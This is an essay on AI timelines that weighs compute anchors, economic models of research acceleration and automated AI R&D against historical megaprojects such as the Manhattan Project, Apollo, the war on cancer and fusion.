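Natural selection is a largely blind search that did produce general intelligence. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used it to put a rough upper limit on the compute required for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the estimates were still in flux. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which multiplies three numbers:

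- about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared, some 600 million years ago;
- about 10^21 animals alive at any time, most of them tiny;
- about 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal's nervous system, roughly that of a nematode worm.

Cotra's "evolution anchor" is 10^41 FLOP. That much compute should be enough to develop transformative AI if human engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did. Cotra gave this anchor only 10 percent of the weight in the final forecast, alongside five lower estimates.

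Rerunning evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^15 times as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP, itself large by today's standards. If the training run costs $100 million, rerunning evolution at the same price per FLOP would cost $10^23, about a billion times what the world economy produces in a year. No investor can pay that, so the price of computing would have to fall enormously or researchers would have to find much better methods. If compute grew fourfold a year, growing by a factor of 10^15 would take 25 years. If better methods also cut the compute required to a third each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, and it would take 14 years.

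Critics have proposed very different totals. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collect them. Here they are with the number of years of growth each would take, starting from 10^26 FLOP:

| What the estimate counts | FLOP | Years at 4× a year | Years at 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's energy budget, if all of it did computation as efficiently as a human body | 2 × 10^40 | 24 | 13 |
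| All animals' neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 | 25 | 14 |
| Earth's energy budget, starting from the physical limit on computing efficiency and adjusting down | 10^45 | 32 | 18 |
| Neurons, if evolution on Earth was a million times luckier than usual | 10^47 | 35 | 19 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 56 | 32 |

A millionfold error adds only ten years in the slower case. But both columns assume decades of uninterrupted growth, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

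Sempere objects that Cotra counts the animals' brains but leaves out the world they lived in. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so someone rerunning evolution would have to simulate that as well. Running one copy of the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, but one copy couldn't hold 10^21 worms. The total depends on how much compute each animal's surroundings require, and nobody knows how detailed they would have to be. If simulating a worm's surroundings takes ten times as much compute as simulating its nervous system, the total rises to about 10^42 FLOP, and at ten billion times as much it reaches 10^51.

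*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, by Shulman and Bostrom, raises a subtler problem, an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve. We would see the same history whether intelligence appeared on every suitable planet or on one in a million. If it is one in a million, an engineer might have to rerun evolution a million times, which gives the table's figure of 10^47. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a reply from the forecaster Ege Erdil, who argues that the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years. If so, the long delays typical of very unlikely steps are missing, and the estimate may need no correction.

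Other objections lower the figure. Evolution wasn't optimized to save compute, and its feedback was poor. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that natural selection acts only on how many offspring an animal has. A worm that thinks twice as much provides no extra feedback, so counting its neural operations may overstate how much computation the search required. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn would reduce the anchor's weight to 3 percent for similar reasons.

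Even if 10^41 FLOP were the correct total, researchers with that much compute would still have to design the search, including what to simulate and what to reward. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite, notes that evolution tried many kinds of brain wiring and many rules for how brains change, and that researchers don't know how to specify such a range of designs.

The same report also gives a much lower estimate, Cotra's "lifetime anchor," which the research group Epoch AI describes as the compute a human brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to about 10^24 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times as much, but the resulting models still can't learn continually from their work as people do. Matching the brain's compute has therefore not been enough to produce this ability with the methods used so far.

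Carl Shulman has defended a version of the conversion premise against this worry, arguing that new algorithms soon follow the hardware that makes them worthwhile, so missing ideas seldom delay progress for long. Another reader of Alexander's blog replied that newer algorithms also outperform older ones on old hardware. Earlier researchers would have used them if they had thought of them, the reader argued, so thinking of them must have been a bottleneck. This reply is good but not decisive, because researchers may need a lot of compute to discover a method that runs well on an old machine.

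### More researchers

Nobody plans to rerun evolution, so the practical question is how much faster ordinary research goes when it gets more resources. Economists usually start from an idea production function. The version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology. For AI it might be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the compute required for a given result.
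- dA/dt is the speed of progress, the amount A gains per year.
- L is research labour, such as the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up.
- φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects further progress.

If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that λ is usually no higher than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

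Research teams can duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has ten promising ideas and ten teams, and each team picks an idea at random. On average they test about 6.5 different ideas, because some teams pick the same one. Adding ninety more teams would raise the average number of ideas tested to almost exactly ten. Teams can avoid some of this duplication by talking to each other, but talking takes time, and a rival company may keep its results secret.

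Suppose a barrier would take 20 years to overcome at today's level of effort, and a forecaster expects AGI within five. The speed premise then requires progress to be four times as fast. According to the formula, the field would need four times as many researchers if λ is 1, and sixteen times as many if λ is 0.5. AI companies might manage a fourfold increase in a few years, but finding sixteen times as many people who can do original work would be much harder, even with high salaries.

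The value of φ depends on two opposing effects. Existing knowledge provides tools that make new discoveries easier, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Ord writes φ as 1 − β, where β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same number of researchers adds a constant amount to A each year, so the percentage growth rate halves every time A doubles.

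For A to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. If β is 1 and λ is 0.5, labour has to quadruple. Exponential growth in spending may therefore produce only steady progress, and if spending levels off, progress slows but doesn't stop. Economists have measured this in particular fields, and in several of them keeping up the pace took far more researchers.

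The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which is doubtful for barriers that need a new idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour matters, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

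It also represents progress as a single quantity, so anyone who applies it to a particular barrier assumes the conversion premise, that the extra research leads to progress on that barrier.

### Research that speeds itself up

The calculation changes if AI systems can do the research themselves. The effective number of researchers then depends on how much compute is available and how efficiently the AI uses it. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into the formula and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

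(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Each improvement in AI then adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, each doubling of A would take about 15 percent longer than the one before.

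Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging over the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its initial speed after about 17 months.

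The figure of 17 months is sensitive to the values of λ and β. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1, and a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed. Halving λ to 0.70 and β to 0.505 leaves r unchanged, but it also halves the difference between them, which the acceleration depends on. A tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months.

It is also uncertain whether r is above 1. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent ranges run from well below 1 to above 2. Chan and colleagues warn that the data come from years when compute was also growing fast, so some gains attributed to better methods may have depended on more compute. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which suggests r could be higher. Eventually, r must fall below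 1 because AI progress will run into physical and computational limits.

Ord adds a condition about generation time, the time it takes to use one AI system to produce a better one. The simplest equations imply that growth approaches infinity at a fixed date when r is above 1, but this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If a generation always takes three months, four fit into a year, however good the researchers become. Efficiency could still rise 1,024-fold in that year if successive generations multiplied it by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Nobody expects infinite progress, so Ord's point matters mainly for how steep the rise would be and when it would end.

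Much of the timelines debate depends on which abilities automated researchers need. If AI can do nearly all of AI research without continual learning, a loop with r above 1 could help to solve continual learning soon. But if research itself requires continual learning, because a good researcher builds up judgement over months on a problem, people will have to solve most of that problem before the loop can run at full strength. Abram Demski's forecast of short timelines depends on whether research requires continual learning.

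### More compute with the same people

Companies can buy chips faster than they can find good researchers. How much the extra chips help depends on how well compute can do the researchers' part of the work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the same output at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent.

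The constant-elasticity formula for research output Y is

Y = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is compute, L is labour and a is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a · L^(1−a).

Take equal weights, so that a is 0.5, and start with C, L and Y all at 1. Now compute rises tenfold and labour stays fixed. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and Y = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. With infinite compute the first term in the brackets disappears and Y = 1/0.5 = 2, so output can never more than double. With σ at 1, Y is the square root of 10, or 3.2. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y is 4.3. The differences become far greater as compute grows:

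| Elasticity σ | Output at 10× compute | At 100× | At 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

When σ is below 1, the possible speed-up has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be very high. It is 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A sixteenfold speed-up would turn most twenty-year barriers into one-year barriers, though people sometimes treat σ = 1 as the line between success and failure. A sceptic who relies on the ceiling therefore has to show that σ is well below 1. Studies of AI companies have produced conflicting estimates of σ.

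AI can also change what counts as labour. If it takes over tasks that only people could do, the company's supply of labour for those tasks is no longer fixed. Tadepalli models this by splitting research into many tasks, some that AI can perform and some that only people can. In this model, AI can become more efficient, doing more work per chip on tasks it already performs, or more capable, performing a larger share of the tasks.

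Tadepalli shows that, with compute and staff fixed, lasting acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The condition in the previous section, r above 1, therefore has to hold separately for efficiency and capability.

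The best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency only just passes. Tadepalli ran many simulations with values drawn from the uncertain ranges, and 49 percent produced lasting acceleration. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so the 49 percent figure leaves out one possible obstacle.

The need for experiments could seriously constrain AI progress. Chan and colleagues explain that, according to limited data, software alone can't set off an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A million AI researchers would then be waiting for the same chips. The constraint is much weaker if small experiments predict well what works at large scale. Some methods already make such predictions from very small models, but how many kinds of discovery this works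 for is unclear.

### Steps with a fixed duration

Some parts of a project take the same time however much money it has. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the consequence. If a fraction f of the work can go S times as fast and the rest can't go any faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If one year of a five-year project is fixed waiting time, doing everything else ten times as fast makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast. Doing it a hundred times as fast makes the project 4.8 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the year of waiting would remain, so speeding up the other work can't make the project more than five times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this rule, Amdahl's law, to a less favourable case in science. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole goes only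 about 1.65 times as fast.

The law implies a minimum delay for solving continual learning. Suppose the only convincing test of a new method is to let a model work for a year, and researchers need three rounds of tests because each design depends on the last result. Overcoming the barrier then takes at least three years. A larger budget lets them test a hundred designs in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but each round still takes a year.

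Duraisamy acknowledges that this analysis is simplified. The fixed fraction can shrink if researchers find a quicker test, such as a simulated workplace in which a year of tasks takes a week. People also move to the tasks that AI can't do, an effect that Amdahl's law ignores but Tadepalli's model includes. In that model, σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is zero and extra work can't make up for a shortage at all, while Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited compute, the maximum speed-up is twofold under Amdahl's law and about sixfold with Tadepalli's value. If AI can do 90 percent, the maximum rises from tenfold to more than 360-fold. For fixed waiting time, however, σ is close to zero, since no amount of other work replaces it.

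Trammell argues that the usual models ignore a related limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. In Jones's formula, any speed is possible with enough researchers. But a robot factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify, make and test improvements, usually in several rounds. Raising the limit takes what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as better ways to divide work among AI agents and combine their results.

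If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

Copies of one AI model may also approach problems too similarly. Suppose fifty teams each have a 2 percent chance per year of finding a missing idea. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 64 percent if their attempts are independent, but only 2 percent if all fifty reason in exactly the same way. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, though one that developers can probably reduce.

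### One budget, two forecasts

Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduces the effect of AI on any research field to the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. To make a forecast about a particular barrier, one also needs to know λ, β, and how long the work would take at today's level of effort.

The answer varies greatly within the plausible range of these values. Suppose a barrier would take 20 years to overcome at present effort, including four years of fixed waiting time, and compute rises tenfold while the number of researchers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research output rises by a factor of 1.8, and if λ is also 0.5, the remaining work goes 1.35 times as fast. Overcoming the barrier then takes about 16 years. If σ is 2 and λ is 1, the same work goes 4.3 times as fast and the total is less than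 8 years. With those values and no waiting time, it is less than 5.

A timeline sceptic and someone who expects AGI within five years could therefore agree on the budget and every equation but still disagree about the date, because they assume different values for the equations' parameters. Theory can't supply those values, so they have to be measured. Past data may be a poor guide to them, since economists have tested these models mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

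Better measurements of how fast AI efficiency is improving would be especially useful, because this is the biggest unknown in Tadepalli's simulations and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced lasting acceleration, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. To measure λ and the limits on parallel work, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly repeat what others have done.

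## Large research programmes that succeeded and failed

Nobody has good measurements of those values for AI, but governments have roughly tested the resource argument several times by spending a large sum on one scientific or technical goal. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the moon. The table also includes the Human Genome Project and three programmes that took far longer than their backers hoped or missed their goals. Costs are in US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

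| Programme | Goal | Period and cost | Knowledge at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | 1942–46, $2.2 billion | Uranium atoms can split and release enormous energy | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo | Astronauts on the moon and safely back | 1960–73, $19.4 billion | The laws of motion and working rockets | First landing in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project | The full sequence of human DNA | 1990–2003, about $2.7 billion | A method for reading short stretches of DNA | About 92 percent of the sequence, two years early |
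| US "war on cancer" | Cures for cancer | Since 1971, more than $100 billion | Some useful drugs, but not how cells become cancerous | Cures for some cancers, and a death rate about a third below its 1991 peak |
| Controlled fusion | Electricity from fusing light atoms | Since the early 1950s, tens of billions worldwide | The reaction, which powers the sun | A net energy gain in a laser experiment in 2022, but no power plant |
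| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and understand language | 1982–92, about $400 million | Programming based on logic, and hand-written rules | Fast prototypes with little grasp of language |

The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output in its peak year. Five technology companies plan capital spending for 2026 equal to roughly 2.5 percent of US output, although only part of that pays for research.

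Heavy spending doesn't guarantee success. The US government spent $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, more than it spent on Apollo, but most observers consider the energy research less successful. The Congressional Research Service points out that this research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as low cost and a clean environment, and that its products had to sell on the open market.

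### The Manhattan Project

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) explains that physicists then split atoms by firing positively charged particles at them. The nucleus is also positive and repels them, so only about one in a million hit. A bigger budget would have paid for more accelerators, but they would still have used far more energy than the reactions released.

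Enrico Fermi began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split some of the atoms without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938 that uranium was breaking in two, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released. For four years, physicists had the equipment to discover fission but misread their results. More laboratories repeating the experiment might have noticed sooner, but nobody knew that this was the experiment to fund.

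By 1942 physicists knew that fission releases neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction, and that uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, was the most promising fuel. Much else was uncertain. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote that the theory was full of unverified assumptions and that equally able physicists often made conflicting predictions. Fermi's team did not produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942.

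The Manhattan Project's money went mainly into making bomb material. One possible fuel, uranium-235, is hard to separate from the more common uranium-238 because the two are chemically the same and differ in mass by only about 1 percent. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate them. They could also use a reactor to make plutonium, another possible fuel. In May 1942 a committee compared three separation methods and the reactor, found no clear favourite, and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge and took the other three methods straight to full-scale plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

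None of the separation methods did the whole job well on its own, so by 1945 engineers were running them in series. A thermal diffusion plant, added in 1944, enriched the uranium slightly, a second plant enriched it further by passing it as a gas through fine barriers, and magnetic separation completed the enrichment. Lenfle concludes that a manager who funds rival methods doesn't have to pick a winner, and can combine them or add new ones along the way.

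Work on a rival method also saved the plutonium bomb. The original design fired one piece of plutonium into another, but in 1944 scientists found that plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early for this to work. They switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. A small group had been studying it since 1943. Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, describe how the team had to experiment without adequate theory or instruments. The team tested a working bomb about a year after the switch. The project used its money and people to solve a hard design problem quickly, though someone had already had the central idea.

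The industrial plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge took about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and the research laboratory at Los Alamos took 4 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. AI companies also spend far more on infrastructure than on researchers, and a proponent of the resource argument can fairly reply that this worked in the 1940s. But the plants were useful because physicists already knew which materials a bomb needed. Early cost estimates were also far too low. The first was about $148 million, a fifteenth of the final cost, and the project survived because wartime leaders gave it almost unlimited funds in secret.

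Germany's wartime programme shows that scientific knowledge alone was not enough to build an atomic bomb. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin, but Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Their government never committed resources comparable to those of the Manhattan Project.

Funding rival methods can raise the chance of success, but each extra method adds less than the one before. If each method has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 percent with one method, 75 with two, 88 with three, 94 with four and 97 with five. The second method adds 25 percentage points and the fifth only 3. Lenfle cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, who similarly concluded that extra approaches add little beyond three or four.

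Trying several methods at once helps less if they all depend on the same unknown fact. Every route to the bomb required a fast chain reaction to be physically possible. If the chance of that had been 50 percent, no number of separation plants could have raised the overall chance of success above 50 percent. Similarly, ten approaches to continual learning could all fail because they lack the same insight. Richard Nelson, an economist who studied parallel research at RAND in 1959, recommended it when time is short and too little is known to choose a method. With more time, he preferred to do more background research first.

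### Apollo and the human genome

Apollo needed no new laws of nature. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the moon landing built on proven technology and that engineers could easily see what worked. Some of the engineering was still very hard. In the moon rocket's F-1 engines, the burning fuel could become unstable and destroy the engine, and no theory could reliably predict which designs would be safe. Engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests, setting off small bombs inside running engines and changing the design until the flame steadied itself. Spending on tests could make up for the lack of a reliable theory because each test gave a clear result within seconds.

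The Human Genome Project started with a method that worked but cost too much. Frederick Sanger had published a way to read DNA in 1977, and by 1990 machines had automated part of it. Reading each letter still cost several dollars, and the human genome has about three billion letters. The project paid for better machines, software and large sequencing centres, which brought the price down. Competition also sped up the public project after 1998, when a private company, Celera, began sequencing the genome with a different way of assembling the pieces.

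The 8 percent of the human genome that was still missing in 2003 was largely repetitive stretches. Sequencing machines at the time read DNA in short pieces, and many pieces from these stretches looked alike, so software couldn't tell where they belonged. Buying more of the same machines wouldn't have solved this. Researchers finished the sequence in 2022 with new machines that read much longer pieces.

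### Cancer, fusion and Japan's Fifth Generation

In January 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the moon. The National Cancer Act followed in December and authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, compared with the roughly $230 million a year that the National Cancer Institute had been spending. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence.

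Doctors had surgery, radiation and some effective drugs, but nobody knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous, so researchers could not design treatments to block the process. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared the plan to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity. The institute spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of cases, but research on a chicken tumour virus led Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus to discover in 1976 that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer when altered.

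Understanding like this eventually led to treatments, such as imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia. Researchers first noticed the abnormal chromosome behind the disease in 1960, but it took decades to find the cause, which is that two genes fuse and produce an overactive enzyme. Chemists developed imatinib to block that enzyme. The first trial began in 1998, and US regulators approved the drug about three years later, in 2001. About 90 percent of the patients who took it in the main trial were alive after five years.

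The programme's gains have been real but uneven. About 70 percent of Americans with cancer now live at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about half in the mid-1970s, although earlier detection accounts for part of the increase. The age-adjusted cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) noted that doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer. Breast cancer is now a better example of slow progress than of failure, because the US death rate from it has fallen by more than 40 percent from its 1989 peak.

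Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, describe a long-running dispute over how to spend US health research money. Many politicians and patient groups want projects aimed directly at treatments, while many biologists want to understand the body first because they think cures are almost impossible to identify otherwise.

Fusion researchers understood the reaction from the start. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, as in the sun and in the hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952. But nuclei repel each other, so a reactor must heat its fuel above 100 million degrees and keep it dense and confined long enough for nuclei to fuse. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. The hot gas becomes turbulent and leaks heat, which made it much harder to confine than physicists expected.

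Fusion is a poor test of what a large budget can do, because governments never provided the budget researchers asked for. A 1976 US plan set out several levels of spending. The highest was supposed to produce a demonstration plant by about 1990, while the lowest might never produce one. Congress cut the programme in the 1980s and spending fell below even the lowest level, so nobody knows whether the faster plan would have worked.

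Fusion researchers have still made progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant would have to produce far more energy for the electricity it uses. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2016. Under the 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034, and the first experiments with the fuel mixture a power plant would use will begin in 2039. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, but in late 2026 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid.

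Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government launched in 1982, had the goals closest to AGI. It aimed to build, within ten years, computers that could reason, converse and translate. Its leaders chose a single approach, in which programmers write knowledge as logical rules and many processors draw conclusions from them at once. Engineers built working machines that ran more than 100 million logical steps a second, about the lower end of their target. But the machines understood little language, because fast reasoning didn't supply the knowledge that people use to understand a sentence. Ordinary computers also improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones.

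The goal was achievable, as today's language models show, but the project lacked both the method and the compute. The larger translation model in the original transformer paper took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The world's fastest supercomputer in 1993, which performed about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per second, would have needed more than ten years to train it. In 1992 it was correct both to doubt that logic programming would produce fluent translation and to expect that computers would eventually translate well.

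### Nelson's question and three rules

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the moon couldn't provide safety, health and good schools for many of its citizens. According to a summary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, part of the answer was that people lacked the know-how to solve these problems, and developing it was hard because they disagreed about what was wrong and what would count as success.

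Nelson later considered the alternative explanation that some fields progress faster because they get more money. This is partly true. Drug companies have neglected some tropical diseases because the patients are too poor to pay much. But many problems remain unsolved even though anyone who solved them would make a fortune. Nelson's own explanation is that know-how advances quickly where people can run well-defined experiments and get fast, reliable feedback. Spending heavily on practical solutions is "a poor bet" where understanding is weak.

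In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this into three rules for when a technological fix is likely to work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* and Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, give them in nearly the same words:

1. The technology largely embodies the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine protects most people who receive it, even where the health system works badly.
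2. People can judge its effects by clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with methods of teaching children to read. No reading method has dominated for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson find no compelling evidence of improvement, even over a century. When a problem doesn't meet their rules, they advise funders to expect success only in the long term, with a significant chance of failure.

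Here is how the six programmes compare, judged by what people knew when each began:

| Programme | Clear cause and effect | Clear test of success | Existing technical core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Only in part |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes, rockets |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes, Sanger's method |
| War on cancer | No, for most cancers | Yes, but often after years | Only in part |
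| Controlled fusion | Yes | Yes | No, several rival designs |
| Fifth Generation | No | For speed, but less so for understanding | Yes, but unsuited to language |

The successes score better, as the rules predict, but the match is only approximate. The Manhattan Project had no working chain reaction when it began, and the Fifth Generation project had a well-developed core that didn't lead to its goal. Anyone who scores old programmes also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to find the expected pattern. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind it and no standard technique to improve. The rules are more useful for adjusting an estimate of a programme's chances than for ruling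 out success.

### Does AI have a technical core?

People who expect AGI soon can point to an obvious candidate for the core method. Companies train a large transformer on a great deal of data, then train it further with human feedback and on tasks whose answers they can check. Thousands of researchers use variations of this recipe, and an improvement from one group often works for others. On this view, the lack of continual learning is like the high price of DNA sequencing in 1990, a shortcoming of a method that basically works. Nor does this view require a full theory of intelligence. According to ASU News, the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers improved the technology for two centuries afterwards.

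Sceptics such as Rich Sutton and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubt that this recipe is the core of general intelligence, though they can accept that it is an excellent core for writing software or proving theorems. If they are right, the companies' position is closer to that of the Fifth Generation project, whose engineers kept making their machines faster at something that didn't produce understanding. Sutton estimates that language models are about a quarter of intelligence, which implies that the other three quarters have no established core yet.

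Progress on the missing ability could help decide between these views. Researchers could measure how much of a new job a model retains after a month of work. If each generation of models does better, even from a low level, the existing methods probably contain most of what is needed. If the score stays flat while the same models improve at everything else, the problem probably needs a different core method, and a larger budget for the current one is weak evidence that a solution will come soon.

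AI does well on the second rule where tasks are verifiable. Software tests give a clear pass or fail, often within seconds, much like a test of Apollo's engines. AI does less well on tasks such as running a company or doing years of original research, where results arrive slowly and people disagree about how to judge them. AGI also has no agreed test, because its definitions vary so much. Foray and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each ended once they had produced one particular capability, and that the government that paid for it was also its user. An AI company that wants to automate its own research is in a similar position, but one that wants to build AI for every job has many more customers to satisfy.

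The first rule is the hardest to apply. Scaling laws reliably link more compute to lower error in predicting text. Nobody has shown that lower error leads to every ability people have, though it has led to many that critics didn't expect. A sceptic who names a barrier should therefore explain why lower error won't lead to that particular ability, and a proponent should give some evidence that it will.

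### What these cases cannot show

Historical analogies suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that lasted or became famous. Suppose governments have run fifty large programmes and ten succeeded, a rate of 20 percent. If people remember nine of the successes and four of the failures, the success rate among the programmes they remember is 69 percent. The Federation of American Scientists lists calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, AIDS, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. The World Science Festival names only Apollo and the Human Genome Project as programmes that might match the Manhattan Project's scale and success.

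Sceptics can select cases too, by citing fusion and cancer and leaving out barriers that money removed without much publicity. The six programmes here include three successes because that makes a useful comparison, so their success rate is not evidence of how often large programmes succeed.

The effect of money is also hard to separate from that of good timing. Governments often fund a programme because experts think the problem is ready to solve. The United States expanded its atomic bomb project after encouraging calculations from Britain, and Congress funded Apollo after a person had flown in space. Such programmes may therefore have succeeded partly because governments chose problems that were ready to solve. The war on cancer is informative because public demand drove it more than scientific readiness did, but it is a single case. Nobody can rerun any of these programmes with half the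 budget to see what would change. Studies of many grants and research fields can better isolate the effect of money, though they cover less dramatic goals.

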